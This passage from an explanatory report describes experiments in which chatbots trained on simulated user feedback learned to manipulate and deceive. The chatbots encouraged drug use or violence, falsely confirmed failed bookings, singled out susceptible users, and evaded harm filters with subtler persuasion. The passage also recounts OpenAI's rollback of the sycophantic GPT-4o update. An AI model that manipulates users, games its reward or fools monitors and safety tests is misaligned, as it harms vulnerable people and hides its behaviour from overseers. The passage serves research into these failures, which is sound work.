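A developer can also keep ordinary training and add common safeguards, such as penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point or stopping training early. Farquhar and colleagues object that distance from the starting point has no direct connection to danger. A chatbot that tells a recovering addict "yes" instead of "no" may have moved only a little. Another option, quantilization, aims for a fairly good result instead of the best one, but the designer has to decide how good is good enough. Feedback on individual steps is not enough either, since models that received it during ordinary training in the coding and loan tasks still learned to hack.

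Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues tested two further safeguards on chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training, and trained it on feedback from users simulated by a language model. In each round, the simulated users rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained the chatbot with KTO, using the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, and repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

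The experiments used four settings and about 128,000 opening prompts. At first, all the simulated users were susceptible, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then tried to stop it with a filter, in which a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed from the training data any conversations it judged harmful.

| Setting | What the chatbot learned | What happened with the filter |
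|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | To encourage drug use, violence or theft when users wanted encouragement | The filter removed much of the harmful data, but the chatbot could still learn harmful replies from borderline cases |
| Help with bookings | To claim that failed bookings had succeeded | The chatbot stopped lying and talked users out of booking instead |
| Advice on a risky action | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users took the risk | The filter missed much of the subtle nudging |
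| Political questions | To agree strongly with even extreme views | As in therapy-style conversations |

Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so a short horizon offered little protection. The researchers also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training was unstable and did not make the behaviour significantly worse. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation over long horizons more effective.

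The assumption that everyone is susceptible is least realistic for therapy, so the researchers also varied the share of susceptible users in that setting. When only 2% were susceptible, the chatbot learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Background notes described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot learned to target susceptible users even faster in a version where they liked red and the others liked blue. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot had to work out during the conversation which kind of user it faced, and it made more mistakes. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

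Targeting susceptible users barely affects an average score. If encouragement raises a susceptible user's rating from 4 to 9, and 2% of users are susceptible, the average over all users rises by only 0.1. Measured satisfaction would barely fall if a company removed the behaviour, but for the same reason the company might never notice the behaviour in its statistics.

Mixing safety data into each round was the less effective safeguard. Even when this data made up as much as 75% of the training set, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were also poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged, and when 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot's scores did not differ from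 the original model's.

Filtering often helped, but none of the four versions was clearly best. One used written principles, another used a five-point scale of harm, and a third used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. The booking result is the clearest case of a remedy making the problem worse. The researchers had told the filter that users could not see the booking system's responses and that hiding an error was deceptive. The chatbot then learned to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which is harder to detect than a false confirmation. The tampering detector in the Unlock Door task failed in a similar way.

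These results show what such training can produce, but not how often it does so with real people. The booking system always failed, and in the advice setting, users who took the harmful action then had a good experience, which the researchers call unrealistic. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the effect is not limited to one small model.

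Training on feedback from paid annotators is another protection that sacrifices fairly little capability. A chatbot usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot learn to exploit that person's particular weaknesses, though it can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general. The company gives up some personalization, which is one of the main reasons to train on users' own feedback.

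### The GPT-4o rollback

A few months after these experiments, a milder version of the problem appeared in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and users found it excessively flattering. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

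The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings probably amplified the shift because user feedback can favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode does not show how much the ratings alone contributed.

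The release decision is clearer evidence that a measured score can mislead. Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its other evaluations also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on releases tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Undoing the update meant losing user approval that the company had decided it should not have sought.

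OpenAI then made behaviour problems a reason to block a release even when user tests look good, and began to add sycophancy tests to its release process. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company also promised to refine training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy. It did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it described in a later post as often useful.

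In a passage that the developer Simon Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. OpenAI could respond by rewarding the model for users' satisfaction months later, which might discourage flattery but would also reward the model for making users dependent. Or it could keep rewarding the model over short periods and ask an overseer to forecast the later effects, as MONA does, but this would require extra judgments.

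### What laboratories and platforms have disclosed

Public statements give only indirect evidence about whether companies use these designs. Farquhar and colleagues' advice against MONA came from researchers at Google DeepMind, but it appeared in a research paper and is not company policy. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes training that rewards each response, which resembles a short horizon. However, OpenAI does not present this as protection against influence, and its account mentions none of the other designs. The changes it lists mostly concern how it tests models and decides whether to release them.

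In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues identify two companies, Replika and Chai Research, as publicly known to optimize some form of user feedback. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm occurred on such platforms. They suggest that training for engagement could explain some of these conversations, but have no direct evidence that it did.

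Outsiders would often have trouble telling whether a company uses one of these designs. Farquhar and colleagues published the code for their gridworld, but they say they cannot share proprietary details of the training procedure for their language-model experiments. A platform could also shorten its horizon or penalize shifts in preferences without visibly changing its product.
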